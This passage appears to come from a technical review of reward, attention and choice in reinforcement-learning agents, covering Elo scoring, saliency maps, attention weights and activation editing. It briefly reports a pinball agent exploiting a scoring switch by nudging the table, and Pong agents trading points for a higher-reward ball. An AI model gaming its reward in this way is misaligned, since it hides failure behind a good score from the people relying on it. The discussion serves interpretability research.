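Brown and Young tested agents on 24 objects, which combined four colours with six shapes. One colour (green) and two shapes (the circle and the hollow diamond) had never been part of a training goal. The objects form 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs, too many to take in as separate choice frequencies, so Brown and Young summarised the choices by giving each object an *Elo score*, a rating best known from chess.

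The method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each object a positive strength *s* and assumes that the agent chooses between two objects in proportion to their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

The odds of choosing A are then $s_A/s_B$. Elo scores put the strengths on a logarithmic scale by setting $s = 10^{V/400}$, where *V* is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $s_A$ gives

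$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

If A scores 100 points more than B, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10<sup>−0.25</sup> is about 0.562, the model predicts that the agent will choose A with probability 1/1.562, or 64%. The predicted probability is 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91% for a gap of 400. These predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them.

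The model applies even if the agent always makes the same choice in a given maze. Such an agent could still choose A in 64% of mazes, because the layout and the distances to the objects vary between mazes.

Null outcomes need an extra step, because the formula compares only two options at a time. Brown and Young treated "no goal" as another competitor and split each three-way result into three comparisons, leaving out one outcome each time and rescaling the other two. For agent 1 in the table above:

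| Comparison | Calculation | Result | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 / (60 + 30) | 67% | 120 |
| A against no goal | 60 / (60 + 10) | 86% | 311 |
| B against no goal | 30 / (30 + 10) | 75% | 191 |

They then shifted all the scores so that "no goal" scored zero. If this pair were the only evidence, A would score 311 and B would score 191. A negative score means that, by the model's estimate, the agent would fail to reach the object more often than not if it were the only one present.

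An object's score therefore reflects both preference and ability. If an agent got lost more often, all of its scores would move towards zero or below, even if it still favoured the same objects by the same margins. The gap between two objects' scores is the better measure of preference. Brown and Young summarised how an agent responds to a feature, such as redness, by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it.

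Large gaps are less reliable than small ones. Choosing A in 97 of 100 episodes corresponds to a gap of about 604 points and choosing it in 99 corresponds to about 798, although a difference of two episodes is well within sampling error. Near an even split, two more episodes add only about 14 points. Accidental contact also limits how large the gaps can be. In mazes where an agent with a full preference reached its object first only 80% of the time, no gap would be much larger than 241 points.

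### Choices that no scores can fit

The model makes a prediction that can fail. Because the odds are ratios of strengths, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ over } C)}{P(C \text{ over } A)} = \log \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} + \log \frac{P(B \text{ over } C)}{P(C \text{ over } B)}$$

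An agent that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should therefore choose A over C about 84% of the time. Suppose it chooses C over A 70% of the time instead. Its preferences then form a cycle, and no scores can reproduce them, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The model's best fit gives all three objects the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time.

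A neural network could behave like this if the presence of one object changed its response to another. For example, an agent might choose crosses over diamonds and diamonds over rings, but respond so much more weakly to crosses when a ring is in the picture that it chooses the ring over the cross.

The agents' training didn't rule out such circles, so Brown and Young tested how well scores could predict choices. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs and divided each agent's pairs into four groups of 69. They fitted scores to three groups, used them to predict the fourth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. This method, called *four-fold cross-validation*, ensures that scores are tested only on pairs that weren't used to fit them. On average, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the pairs the researchers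 counted, with a standard error of 0.18 points across almost 300 agents, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

Brown and Young left out near-ties, the pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. This is reasonable because the direction of a 52–48 split after 100 episodes is mostly luck, but it means the 89.73% accuracy covers only the clearer choices. If a fifth of all pairs were near-ties and the scores predicted them no better than guessing, accuracy over all pairs would be about 82%.

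Sampling error can also create apparent preferences. An agent with no preference between two objects would produce a split of 55–45 or wider in more than a third of sets of 100 episodes. Such pairs would pass the cut-off, but no method could predict which object would appear preferred. Part of the error rate of roughly one in ten must come from this rather than from inconsistency in the agents.

Predicting the direction of a choice is also easier than predicting its frequency. If an agent chose A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, but A over C only 55% of the time, the scores could predict every direction correctly and still miss the frequencies. Predictions from Brown and Young's scores differed from the held-out frequencies by 9 percentage points on average. With 100 episodes, sampling error alone would produce a difference of about 4 points near an even split, and more where null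 outcomes left few episodes to count. The mean squared error was 0.034, so the root-mean-square error was 18 points, twice the average error. Most predictions must therefore have been close and a minority far off.

The small standard error means that the average is precise for this collection of agents, but it probably overstates the amount of independent evidence, because 96 of the agents began their second stage of training as copies of 12 others.

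The result is good evidence that a single ranking describes most of an agent's clear choices in these mazes, so the scores are a reasonable summary for comparing agents with different training. It is weaker evidence that an agent has a goal in any richer sense. For example, an agent might move towards red and ignore everything else. Six of the 24 objects are red, so it would have a clear preference in the 108 pairs that contain exactly one red object and no preference in the other 168. If it always reached one of the two objects, about 62 of those 168 pairs would still show a wide enough split by chance to be counted, and the scores would predict about half of them correctly. The scores would therefore predict about 82% of all the counted pairs correctly, although a simple colour detector could produce all of the agent's behaviour. With a detector that also responded more strongly to some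 shapes, fewer pairs would be left to chance and the percentage would be higher.

The cross-validation also held out pairs of objects rather than individual objects. Each object appears in 23 pairs, about 17 of which helped determine its score, so the test never involved predicting how an agent would respond to an object it had never faced. It also didn't vary the kind of maze or how hard an object was to reach. An agent might favour a red cross over a blue ring on average but take the ring whenever the cross was ten steps further away. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary the distances deliberately and record how much further the agent would walk to reach the object it usually chose.

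## Measuring which objects an agent attends to

Choice counts show where an agent goes, but not which parts of the picture it responds to. A *saliency map* can help by estimating how strongly each pixel influences the network's output. Some networks also calculate attention weights, which an experimenter can read directly.

### Four ways to make a saliency map

The simplest method uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explained it by starting with a model whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels, so that the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is more complicated, but for images very close to a given image $I_0$ it behaves approximately like a weighted sum. The weights are the derivatives of the output S:

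$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = |w_{ij}|$$

For a Pong agent, S could be the score that the network gives to moving the paddle up. $M_{ij}$ is how fast that score changes as the pixel in row *i* and column *j* gets slightly brighter or darker. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map.

The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be misleading. Suppose the score for "up" depends on the ball's brightness *b*, from 0 to 1, as S = min(5*b*, 1). The score stops rising once *b* reaches 0.2, so the gradient is zero at a brightness of 0.9, even though erasing the ball would reduce the score from 1 to 0.

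Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, discuss this problem, known as saturation, but their own method addresses a different one. The gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person, which fills the map with speckles. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image *n* times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

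Averaging doesn't fix saturation. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would almost never lower the ball's brightness from 0.9 to below 0.2. Smilkov and colleagues also had to judge their maps largely by eye, because nobody knows what the correct map for a real network looks like.

Another approach is to remove information from part of the picture and see how much the output changes. Covering a patch with a grey square would do this, but it would also add edges to the image. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blurred the patch:

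$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij}, \qquad S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j)) \rVert^2$$

Here A is a blurred copy of the frame, and $M_{ij}$ is a mask (not the gradient map above) that is strongest at pixel (*i*, *j*) and fades with distance. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\pi_u$ is the list of scores the network gives to the actions. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain, so the scores should change if the agent needs that position. Each blur requires another run of the network. Greydanus and colleagues blurred around every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs instead of 6,400 for an 80-by-80 frame.

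Their agent had a memory, and they blurred only the latest frame. As the ball approached the paddle, the map showed very little saliency on the ball. They suggested that the ball's movement was so predictable that the agent hardly needed the latest frame. Low saliency therefore doesn't prove that an agent ignores an object. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares blurring with several other ways of altering the image, including random masks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) passes on the advice to work out first which kind of change suits the task.

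*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the neurons that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set the relevance of the output neuron equal to the output itself. Each neuron *k* then passes its relevance $R_k$ back to its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

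$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of neuron *i* and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron *k*. Relevance is neither lost nor added along the way, so every layer has the same total. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contribute 3 and −1, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −1.

Bach and colleagues note that many different rules would preserve the total. For Pong, Beylier and colleagues used a rule that counts only positive contributions, which would give the two inputs relevance values of 2 and 0. An object that affects a decision only by suppressing neurons could therefore receive little or no relevance. At the first layer, they divided relevance according to the squared weights, regardless of pixel brightness, so empty pixels next to an object can receive some of it.

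### From pixels to objects

A saliency map of a Pong frame contains 84 × 84 = 7,056 values, and a viewer can easily find in it the pattern they expect. Beylier and colleagues reduce the map to an *attention profile*, which has one number per object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) used a similar idea for Breakout, a game in which the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks. It tracked how much relevance fell on the ball, the paddle and the tunnel through the bricks across 500 game states.

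To compute the profile, Beylier and colleagues first use LRP to trace the output back to the last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons. They keep the smallest set of neurons, S, that carries at least 90% of the relevance in that layer. For each neuron *k* in this set, they start again with a relevance of 1 in that neuron and 0 in the others, and trace it back to the pixels. They add up the relevance on each object's pixels, weight the sum by the relevance of the neuron, add the results for all the neurons, and average over a set of inputs, X:

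$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

$P_o$ is the set of pixels that belong to object *o*.

Suppose a frame shows two balls and a paddle, and the hidden layer has only four neurons, with relevances of 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5. The first two carry 80% of the total and the first three carry 95%, so the fourth is left out. Tracing the other three back to the pixels might give:

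| | Relevance of neuron | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Paddle | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Neuron 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum | | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

For ball 1, the weighted sum is 5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 3.1. If a second frame gives 2.3 for ball 1, 1.2 for ball 2 and 3.5 for the paddle, the averages are 2.7, 1.6 and 3.0. Leaving out the background, ball 1 receives 37% of the attention, ball 2 22% and the paddle 41%.

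An object's share of attention can rise just because attention to another object has fallen. If the paddle's average dropped from 3.0 to 1.0 and nothing else changed, ball 1's share would increase from 37% to 51%.

Beylier and colleagues use the same 50 inputs for every agent in an environment and at every stage of training, so a change in the profile during training must come from the network's weights. They took three inputs from each of 10 untrained and 10 trained agents, and kept 50 of the 60. Every object has to be visible in each input, and no two may overlap. This rules out some important moments, such as those when ball 2 is out of play. The number of inputs affected the exact values, but the overall pattern was similar even with far fewer than 50.

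Adding up relevance across an object's pixels favours large objects. If a ball covers 4 pixels with a relevance of 0.1 each and a paddle covers 32 pixels with 0.05 each, the paddle receives four times as much attention (1.6 against 0.4), although each of its pixels matters half as much. This may partly explain why untrained networks gave more attention to an enlarged ball in Beylier and colleagues' tests. Reporting attention per pixel as well as per object would help reveal this effect, as would comparing each trained network with itself before training.

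Comparing an agent's map with one from an untrained network is useful even when the objects are the same size. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made blur-based maps for agents in six Atari games and compared them with a model of where human players look. The correlation was 0.32 after training and 0.17 before it, so some of what a map highlights comes from the picture and the structure of the network.

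Much of the saliency may also fall outside the objects. When Beylier and colleagues included the background in the profile, the gradient, SmoothGrad and blurring each put more than 60% of the saliency there. Small values across many background pixels can add up to this much. If the objects cover 200 of the 7,056 pixels, and an average background pixel has a twentieth of the saliency of an average object pixel, the background receives 63% of the total. Beylier and colleagues took absolute values for these three methods, so random positive and negative values could not cancel out.

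Saliency on the background can be correct. A network that tracks the ball should be sensitive to the empty pixels beside it, because the ball would appear there if it moved. A blur centred a few pixels from the ball also blurs the ball itself. LRP put more of its relevance on the objects, which Beylier and colleagues took as support for making it their main method. Concentrating relevance on the objects makes the profile easier to interpret, but doesn't guarantee that the map is accurate.

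Beylier and colleagues also started LRP from the network's output, but used the other three methods to measure influence on the last hidden layer as a whole. In an A2C agent, both the policy and the critic use that layer. An object could therefore receive high saliency under those three methods because the critic uses it to predict returns, even if it has no effect on the agent's actions. This might help explain why the three methods assigned more saliency to the agent's displayed score than LRP did. Beylier and colleagues suggest instead that saliency from the paddle spilled over onto the score when the two were close together.

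### Attention weights inside the network

Some networks contain *attention layers*, which calculate how much of each input to pass on. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, studied driving agents with a transformer-based encoder of this kind. Instead of pixels, the encoder receives 280 *tokens*, lists of numbers that each describe something like a nearby vehicle, a point on the road or a waypoint on the route. It compares 16 learned *queries*, Q, with a *key*, K, for each token, and turns the results into weights:

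$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The softmax function ensures that the weights for each query are positive and add up to 1. Dividing by the square root of the key's length, $d_k$ (here 16), keeps the numbers in a convenient range. Benabdelouahad and colleagues averaged the weights over all the queries and over the two *heads*, which perform the same kind of calculation in parallel. They then added up the weights in each of five categories, such as road points and other vehicles.

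These weights are exact, and the experimenter doesn't have to choose a blur or a propagation rule. The size of a category still matters, just as the size of an object does in a saliency map. Road points make up 200 of the 280 tokens, so they would receive 71% of the attention if every token got the same amount. In one agent they received about 52%, or 0.73 times that share.

But a large weight doesn't guarantee a large influence. The encoder multiplies each weight by a *value* that it computes from the token and adds up the results. For simplicity, suppose each value is a single number. If a vehicle has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1, it contributes 0.06. A waypoint with a weight of 0.4 and a value of 2 contributes 0.8, over 13 times as much. Later layers can then amplify or cancel either contribution.

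Researchers disagree about how well attention weights explain a model's decisions. Benabdelouahad and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace, who found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and Wiegreffe and Pinter, who showed that the weights can be informative after proper validation. Benabdelouahad and colleagues avoid this dispute by claiming only that reward changes how the weights are distributed. Their measurements can support that claim, but cannot show whether an agent would have driven differently if a vehicle had been absent.

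### Testing what a map suggests

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen examined 46 claims about agents' behaviour that 11 papers had based on saliency maps. The papers offered further experimental evidence for only three of them. Atrey and colleagues then tested some typical claims by changing the game's state. In Breakout, a map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming for it. When the researchers moved the bricks and the gap sideways, the gap's saliency changed considerably, so it had depended at least partly on the gap's position. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, enemies near the player seemed more salient, but moving them closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

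They also altered the score displayed in Amidar, for example by fixing it or changing it at random. The agent's performance fell by different amounts depending on the change, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. So the saliency map correctly indicated that the score mattered to the agent, but it was little help in predicting how a change in the score would affect the agent's play.

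Beylier and colleagues designed their method with these criticisms in mind. They give the same inputs to agents trained under different conditions and compare the results, which removes some of the bias. For instance, if the brighter ball gets extra saliency in every agent, that alone won't create a difference between agents trained with different rewards. This comparison doesn't remove a bias that changes with training.

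They also checked whether agents hit the ball they attended to more often. Agreement between attention and choice is encouraging, but a change in reward could affect both, so the measured attention may not show what caused the choice. Altering the object itself is a better test. Beylier and colleagues did this in Breakout by changing the colour of the bricks and measuring the effect on the score.

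As a last safeguard, they repeated the main Atari and Pong comparisons with all four saliency methods. The broad patterns agreed, although the amounts of attention differed. This agreement is useful, but it is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be, because SmoothGrad is an average of gradient maps. Guo and colleagues also found an average correlation of 0.92 between the maps of agents trained from different seeds, but this doesn't show that the maps are accurate, because a biased method can give equally consistent results.

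Saliency maps are most useful for suggesting experiments. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict reward in a small grid world, where an agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. The network received the frames before and after each move, but its gradient saliency map showed that it was sensitive mainly to the second frame. They guessed that it was predicting a reward whenever no goal was visible, since the agent hides the goal by covering it. They confirmed this with handmade images. The network predicted a reward of about 1 when an image had no goal, and about 0 when it had two goals, one of them covered by the agent.

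Michaud and colleagues then trained new agents in a world with two goals, using this faulty network's output as the reward. These agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The map had helped show what the network's output depended on, but the error made little difference to the agents' behaviour.

### Changing the network's internal activity

An experimenter can also change the activity inside a network and see whether the agent goes somewhere else. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this with a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. In mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

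About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids with the cheese in different places and identified 11 channels in which high activations moved with the cheese. When the agent was at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in another maze and checked whether the agent's most probable action changed.

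Across 200 mazes, the agent's action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. This is good evidence that the channels influence the agent mainly through the location of the cheese. The 11% suggests they also carry other information about the maze.

Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by setting just one of 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Changing one activation in each of the 11 channels worked slightly better, raising the average probability of following the direct route to the target, adjusted for the route's length, from 0.647 to 0.695 in 13-by-13 mazes. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

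In another experiment, they recorded the activity in this layer with and without the cheese, and used the difference, V, to alter the activity during a run:

$$\text{activity}' = \text{activity} + \alpha V, \qquad V = \text{activity}_{\text{cheese}} - \text{activity}_{\text{no cheese}}$$

Subtracting the difference (α = −1) made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it again (α = +1) had no effect. The network's response may already have been at its maximum, as with the bright ball in the earlier example. Someone who only strengthened the signal would have wrongly concluded that it didn't matter.

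Mini and colleagues could not use these edits to send the agent to every part of the maze, and directing it to places far from its usual path to the top right was harder. They chose the size of the single-activation edit by trying different values in one maze. An artificial value may create a pattern of activity that never occurs normally, so the agent's response might not show how it usually makes decisions. Replacing activity with recordings from real mazes reduces this problem, although mixing activity from two mazes can still produce an unusual combination.

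A similar experiment could test what attention to ball 2 means in Pong. The experimenter would make pairs of inputs that differ only in the height of ball 2 and check whether the agent's action changes between them. If it does, the experimenter would copy the activity of the hidden neurons with the most relevance for ball 2 from one input to the other. If the paddle then moved as though ball 2 were at the other height, those neurons would be part of how the agent responds to the ball. If the paddle's movement didn't change, either those neurons had little to do with the response or other neurons carried the same information. Copying larger groups of neurons would help to find out which.

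## What changing the reward does to attention and choice

In Beylier and colleagues' Pong experiments, agents trained with different rewards attended to different balls, and they mostly hit the ball they attended to. In a study of driving agents, the reward also affected how attention weights were distributed, although that evidence is weaker. Reward is only one influence on attention, because agents trained on the same reward with different algorithms can also attend to different things.

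### How attention moves during training

Beylier and colleagues tracked the attention profiles of ten agents in each version of Pong, measuring attention as an object's share of the relevance assigned by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In all three versions, attention moved from the displayed scores to the ball or balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and finally to the agent's own paddle. Early in training, attention differed little between balls or between paddles, but the differences grew later.

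The agents' attention to their own paddles rose at about the time they began to play better. This makes sense, because an agent needs to know where both the ball and its paddle are to decide whether to move up or down. But the timing does not show whether the change in attention caused the improvement. In Breakout, attention to the ball and paddle rose before the score noticeably improved.

Other studies found similar sequences. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* followed six training runs in Breakout, and relevance moved from the ball to the paddle and then to the corners of the screen, where the agents had learned to dig tunnels through the bricks. Guo and colleagues found that early in training, agents' saliency maps were more like those of a model that responds only to colour, brightness and orientation. Later, objects linked to reward became more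 salient and irrelevant ones less so. The early pattern might explain why the Pong agents focused on the scores first, which are large, bright digits.

The order was the same in every version of Pong, so it reflects learning the game more than it reflects the reward. The versions differed in which ball received the most attention at the end.

### Which ball the agents attended to

Beylier and colleagues compared the final profiles of 50 agents per version. Agents from version 1, where only ball 1 earned reward, attended more to ball 1, while those from version 2, where both balls earned reward but ball 2 was worth more, attended more to ball 2.

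To test whether the profiles differed consistently, they used a method called *analysis of similarities*, or ANOSIM. It measures the distance between every two agents' profiles and ranks the pairs from most to least similar. The 100 agents from versions 1 and 2 form 4,950 pairs, of which 2,450 join two agents from the same version and 2,500 join agents from different versions. The test statistic compares the average ranks of these two groups:

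$$R = \frac{\bar r_{\text{between}} - \bar r_{\text{within}}}{M/2}, \qquad M = 4950$$

If every same-version pair were more similar than every mixed pair, their average ranks would be 1,225.5 and 3,700.5 respectively. The difference would be 2,475, or M/2, so R would be 1. If the version had no effect on similarity, R would be close to 0. Beylier and colleagues found an R of 0.97, so the two groups of agents hardly overlapped.

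They also reported a p-value of 0.01. To calculate it, the method shuffles the version labels at random, recomputes R, and counts how many shuffles, *b*, give a value at least as high as the real one:

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{99 + 1}$$

The p-value was 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 shuffles, because none of the shuffles matched the real result. The groups overlapped so little that more shuffles would almost certainly have given a much lower p-value.

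A high R means the difference is consistent, but not necessarily large. ANOSIM uses only ranks, so a small difference that appeared in every agent would also give an R near 1. ANOSIM also compares whole profiles, including the paddles and scores, so readers need the average attention to each ball to see what changed. The other three saliency methods also showed more attention to ball 1 in version 1 and to ball 2 in version 2, but LRP showed the clearest gap.

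With 50 agents per version, chance differences between seeds cannot plausibly explain this result. But the change in reward may not be the only cause, because ball 2 also moved differently in version 2.

### Which ball the agents hit

Twenty agents from each version then took the forced-choice test. Agents from version 1 hit ball 1 more often, and agents from version 2 hit ball 2 more often. In each case, this was the ball they attended to more.

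The choices in version 2 fit the rewards well because, as calculated earlier, an agent that has to choose between the balls can expect more from ball 2 unless it never loses a point. But each time it goes to ball 2 at the start of a rally, it lets ball 1 past and loses the point. A designer who added a reward for the second ball to make the game richer would have trained agents to give up points in ordinary Pong. Beylier and colleagues suggest using attention profiles to detect such unintended strategies, because a total score can hide them.

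*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* describes an agent trained to play pinball. After long training, its relevance maps focused on a few high-scoring switches and no longer highlighted the flippers. When the researchers looked at how it played, they found that it never used the flippers and instead nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch and kept scoring. From the score alone, the agent would have seemed excellent at pinball.

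### Why agents still hit the worthless ball

Agents from version 1 kept attending to ball 2, and sometimes hit it in the choice test, although it had never given them any reward. This could have happened for several reasons.

One explanation, noted earlier, is that hitting ball 2 carries no penalty if the agent gets back to ball 1 in time. This works less well for the choice test, where hitting ball 2 means missing ball 1. Agents faced the same choice at the start of rallies during training, and how much reward they lost by choosing wrongly depended on their skill. If an agent that returns ball 1 goes on to win the point 10% of the time, its expected reward is −0.8 for going to ball 1 and −1 for going to ball 2, a difference of only 0.2. If it wins 75% of the time, its expected reward is 0.5 for ball 1 and still −1 for ball 2. The incentive to choose ball 1 is therefore weak early in training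 and much stronger later, so a skilled agent should have learned to choose correctly if it could tell the balls apart.

The network may not always have been able to tell the two balls apart. They look almost the same in greyscale, and in version 1 they also move by the same rules. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the picture, so a filter that detects ball 1 will usually respond to ball 2 as well. To distinguish them, the network has to use the slight difference in brightness or something else, such as the position of the opponent's paddle. This fits the finding that attention profiles barely distinguished the balls early in training.

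An agent could also tell the balls apart and still treat them alike. If it has learned to move its paddle towards any approaching ball, it will do the same for ball 2, even if part of its network represents the difference. Version 0 agents are a useful baseline because they were trained without a second ball, so any tendency to hit ball 2 must come from what they learned about ball 1. If version 1 agents hit ball 2 less often than version 0 agents do, training with the distractor has taught them to ignore it at least partly.

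Some attention to ball 2 may even be useful, because an agent that has to hit one of two similar balls must tell them apart, and information about both can help. Beylier and colleagues describe the attention to ball 2 as misallocated, but the attention profile alone can't establish that. Hits on ball 2 in the choice test are better evidence of a mistake, because each one means the agent gave up ball 1.

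The similarity between the balls seems the most likely explanation for both the attention and the hits, and the habit probably persists because hitting ball 2 does the agents little harm. Two changes to the game would help test this. If similarity is the main cause, agents retrained with ball 2 drawn in a much darker grey should hit it less. If agents can already tell the balls apart but have little reason to act on the difference, a darker ball should change little, while a small penalty for hitting ball 2 should have a large effect.

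People also attend to things that no longer earn them anything. In a typical experiment, described in *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture*, people first search for red or green circles, one colour usually paying more than the other. The rewards then stop, and people search for an unusual shape while trying to ignore objects in the same colours. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, found that a conspicuous distractor slowed searches more if it had earlier been linked to a large reward than to a small one, and this difference faded over several hundred trials. Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2026), in *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture*, cite other studies in which such effects lasted more than a year. In their own experiment with 153 people, a distractor's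 colour showed how many points a fast answer would earn. The high-value colour slowed people by about 10 milliseconds if they occasionally had to report the distractor's colour, but by only about 1 millisecond, which could easily be chance, if they had to report its location. These results parallel Pong only loosely, because Ball 2 had never earned reward in version 1, so agents cannot have attended to it out of habit from earlier rewards, and nothing suggests that the mechanism is the same.

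### Why agreement between attention and choice does not establish a cause

The Pong results are consistent with reward changing attention, which then changes choice, but also with reward changing attention and choice separately.

Attention and choice are not fully independent measurements. If an agent moves its paddle to wherever ball 1 is going, the network's output must depend on something that indicates the position of ball 1. This is usually ball 1 itself, and a good saliency map should then highlight it. The map partly redescribes the agent's behaviour, so some agreement between attention and choice is expected.

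An agent's attention and choice could also disagree. Because the opponent's paddle follows ball 1, an agent could use that paddle to find ball 1 and hit it regularly while paying little attention to the ball itself. Another agent could attend closely to ball 2 to avoid it. Most agents attended to the ball they hit, which is some evidence against these possibilities.

The comparison between versions is also weak evidence about individual agents. Suppose version 1 agents give ball 1 an average of 65% of their attention to the balls and hit it in 80% of trials, while version 2 agents give it 30% and hit it in 25%. Both averages are higher in version 1, but within each version, the agents that attend most to ball 1 might hit it no more often than the others. If attention affects choice, agents with the same reward but different attention should also choose differently. An experimenter could check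 this by correlating attention with choice within each version, though with only 20 agents the correlation would have to be above about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Beylier and colleagues' appendix reports the retrained agents' attention but not their choices, so exchanging the balls' colours doesn't provide a second test of whether attention and choice go together.

### Three rewards for a driving agent

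Benabdelouahad and colleagues looked for effects of reward in a more complex task. Their agents drive a simulated car through short scenes recorded in real traffic. The researchers compared three agents with the same type of network and the same training data. Each had a different reward, and each reward added terms to the previous one:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_{\text{basic}} &= -\,\text{collision} - \text{off-road} - \text{red light}\\
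r_{\text{minimal}} &= r_{\text{basic}} - 0.2\,\text{off-route} + 0.2\,\text{progress}\\
r_{\text{complete}} &= r_{\text{minimal}} + 0.2\,\text{comfort} - 0.1\,\text{speeding} - 0.2\max\!\left(0,\,1-\tfrac{\text{TTC}}{1.5}\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each named event counts as 1 in a step where it happens and 0 otherwise. TTC is the *time to collision*, the number of seconds until the car would hit something if everything kept its current speed and direction. The last term penalizes the car for getting too close. The penalty is 0 when a collision is at least 1.5 seconds away, 0.1 when it is 0.75 seconds away, and almost 0.2 just before impact.

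Attention in this study means the weights in the network's first attention layer:

| Reward | Drives without a failure | Scenes used to measure attention | Attention to route | Attention to road | Attention to other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.7% | 3 | 7.1% | 63.2% | – |
| Minimal | 97.3% | 50 | 33.5% | 42.7% | 4.2% |
| Complete | 97.4% | 50 | 16.4% | 52.1% | 5.6% |

The agent with the minimal reward gave the route almost five times as much attention as the agent with the basic reward, which earned nothing for following it. The route's waypoints make up 10 of the 280 inputs, or 3.6%. The agent with the basic reward still gave them about twice the attention they would get if all inputs received equal attention, possibly because they help to show where the road leads.

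Benabdelouahad and colleagues say that attention to the route follows the amount of navigation reward. This fits the change from the basic to the minimal reward, but not the change from the minimal to the complete reward, which halved attention to the route even though both have the same navigation terms in their formulas. A better explanation is that the complete reward's extra terms made other inputs more useful. Since the attention weights have a fixed total, attention to the route then had to fall. Of the 17 percentage points it lost, about 9 went to the road and only 1.4 to other vehicles.

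The agents' rewards may also have differed in the penalty for leaving the route. Benabdelouahad and colleagues trained the agent with the complete reward themselves, but got the other two from the developers of the simulation software. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025), the developers' paper on that software, gives the penalty as 0.6 instead of 0.2. If the developers used that figure for an agent they shared, its penalty was three times that of the agent with the complete reward. This could account for some of the difference in attention.

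### Similar accuracy, different driving

The three agents completed almost the same share of drives without a collision, leaving the road or running a red light, but they differed in how far they drove as well as in attention. An agent can avoid most accidents by driving slowly, and Charraut and colleagues found that agents with the penalties-only reward covered about 79% of the distance the human driver covered in the recording. Agents that also had a navigation reward covered about 165%.

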